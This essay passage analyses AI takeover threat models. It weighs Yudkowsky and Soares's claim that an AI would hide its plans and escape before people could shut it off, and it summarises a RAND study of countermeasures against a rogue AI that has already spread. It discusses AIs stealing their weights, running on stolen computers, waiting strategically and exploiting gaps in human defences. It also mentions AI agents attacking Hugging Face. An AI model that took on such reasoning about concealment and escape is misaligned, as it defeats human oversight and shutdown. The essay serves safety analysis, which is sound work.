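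Yudkowsky and Soares think people would never get a useful chance to shut off a smarter-than-human AI. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the AI would have a strong incentive to wait and hide its plans until people could no longer respond. By the time its operators noticed it had escaped, it might be running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. It would also know its own weaknesses better than people did and plan around them.

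Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies are reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue. They say that when companies saw AIs plan to steal their own weights, the companies found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as that the AI wasn't competent enough to succeed. The 2026 pauses are a partial counterexample, though it took a real attack on another company to bring them about.

The argument about waiting is a good reply to the claim that an off switch makes people safe. A superintelligence that could foresee defeat would have no reason to start a fight while people could still win, so a long period of good behaviour would be very weak evidence that it was safe. But the argument depends on several assumptions that could be false.

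An AI could escape from a company years before it stopped needing people. Copies in a rogue state's data centre would still depend on that state's power stations, and copies on stolen computers would depend on whoever paid the electricity bill. Escape would make the machines much harder to find, but people who found them could still cut the power. To be safe from people altogether, the AI would have to hide its plans until it no longer needed them, or gain enough human allies to protect it.

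Waiting would also be risky for the AI. Developers replace their best models every few months, so a model that did nothing for years would probably be out of use before it had a chance to act. It would need a safe copy of its weights somewhere, or successors that shared its goals. Another company might also build a stronger AI with different goals in the meantime. These risks might lead an AI to act early, while people could still stop it.

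A less capable system might also alert people to the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no plan to overpower the world, but they alarmed it, and people now take the possibility of a major escape much more seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that such warnings either don't come or don't lead to lasting precautions. The second is easy to believe, because people often relax once a crisis has passed.

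The AI could gain a lot by waiting if people spent the time building what it lacked. Companies want robots that can do factory and maintenance work, and they would install them without the AI secretly encouraging it. The AI would only have to be useful until the robots were good enough. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar slow loss of human influence.

### If the AI had already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), the same RAND scientist considers what could be done after a hostile AI had spread around the world. He looks only at options with global reach that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice.

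| Option | Expected effect | Side effects | Vermeer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Damage to electronics and power grids | Loss of power and communications for people, and a risk of nuclear war | Highly unattractive except in the most extreme case |
| Shutting down the internet | Slower spread and less coordination between copies | Severe harm to the economy, public safety and other essential services | Very hard to do, and wouldn't remove the AI |
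| "Digital vermin" that use up computing power | Fewer computers for the AI to run on | Possible loss of control over the software itself | Speculative |
| "Hunter/killer" AI | Finds the hostile AI and deletes it | A second powerful AI that might escape control | Also speculative, though software tools look more likely to work than the other options |

An electromagnetic pulse can induce damaging voltages in wires and chips, but nobody knows how well it would work against a modern data centre. A building with metal siding and no windows could cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength. Each nuclear explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer calculates that it would take about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back. The pulses could also damage electronics that people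 might need to fight whatever was left of the AI.

The power grid is probably more vulnerable than the data centres, so an electromagnetic pulse might work by cutting off the AI's electricity. Vermeer thinks that if people know which machines to target, they would do better to just cut the power to a group of data centres or a region.

A complete internet shutdown is even less realistic. The network has few central points of failure, and its engineers built it to route around damage. Vermeer considers attacking the systems that direct traffic, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting major exchanges. The directory is the easiest target, because American organisations run most of its central servers and allied countries host the rest. But it exists mainly for people's convenience, and a capable AI could store the numerical addresses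 and use them directly.

Physically disconnecting the main hubs and undersea cables would greatly slow internet traffic, but satellites, domestic lines and private networks would still carry some of it. If the shutdown worked, people would have to organise the rest of the fight without the internet. Copies of an AI that had already agreed on a plan might coordinate better under those conditions than a few hundred governments and companies.

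Vermeer's digital vermin would be simple self-copying programs that competed with the AI for computing power, a bit like an invasive species. The more capable hunter/killer AI would have an advantage over its target because people could give it whole data centres, while the hostile AI might have to run on whatever it could steal. But the restrictions needed to keep the hunter/killer under human control might make it lose to a superintelligence. It would also have to be much better at this kind of fighting than any system people are sure they could build safely.

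Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable defence, that countries should plan their response together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He suggests starting with hunting software and keeping a pulse as the last resort, but says that even all the options together might not be enough.

His pessimism applies to a particularly hard case, in which the AI has already spread around the world and might be able to survive without people to maintain it. People may then have lost their most useful advantage, the AI's dependence on them. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, because they would be difficult to extend worldwide. His results are therefore strong evidence against waiting until an AI has spread, but much weaker evidence on whether people could stop one that still runs in a few known buildings. The planning he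 recommends could make local measures useful over a wider area.

### How long could the dependence last?

To do without people entirely, an AI would need machines that could run power stations, repair data centres and eventually make new chips. Current robots are far from that, although they are improving quickly.

Factories already use many simpler robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than the year before. At that rate the number would double every eight years. Most repeat a few movements in places engineers arranged for them, and people step in when something unexpected happens. The Japanese company Fanuc has a factory where robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. The factory still depends on people for parts, electricity and serious repairs.

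Microsoft's seabed experiment suggests that data centre maintenance could be the easiest of these jobs to do without, at least for a while. An AI with solar panels, batteries and a stock of spare chips might keep a small site running for years with very little labour. But solar panels are easy to see, and people could bomb a site they couldn't switch off. An AI that no longer needed people would still have to hide from them or be able to defend itself.

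An AI would probably take much longer to learn to make advanced chips. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took more than four years from announcement to mass production, even though TSMC already knew how to make the chips and had the US government's support. TSMC could also buy machines and chemicals from suppliers worldwide, while an AI acting against people would have to replace those suppliers or deceive them. A superintelligence might find a simpler way to make computers, but it would have to test its ideas on real materials, probably with human help at first.

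An AI might therefore be able to keep a modest number of copies running without people some years before it could expand without them. Nobody can date either point with confidence. Judging by today's robots, both seem at least several years away at the ordinary pace of progress, but a superintelligence could speed up robot design, and a large industry can already build robots.

People also have some choice about how long an AI depends on them. They could keep crews who know how to run power stations by hand, and keep robots out of enough jobs that machines couldn't run the whole supply chain from mine to data centre. This would cost money, and companies that automated fully might undercut those that didn't. Researchers at RAND see no straightforward regulation that would limit dangerous combinations of robotics and AI without hindering innovation, and they urge governments to start on the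 problem before the technologies are in full use. If governments wait until robots can run the power stations, people may no longer be able to cut off an AI's power.
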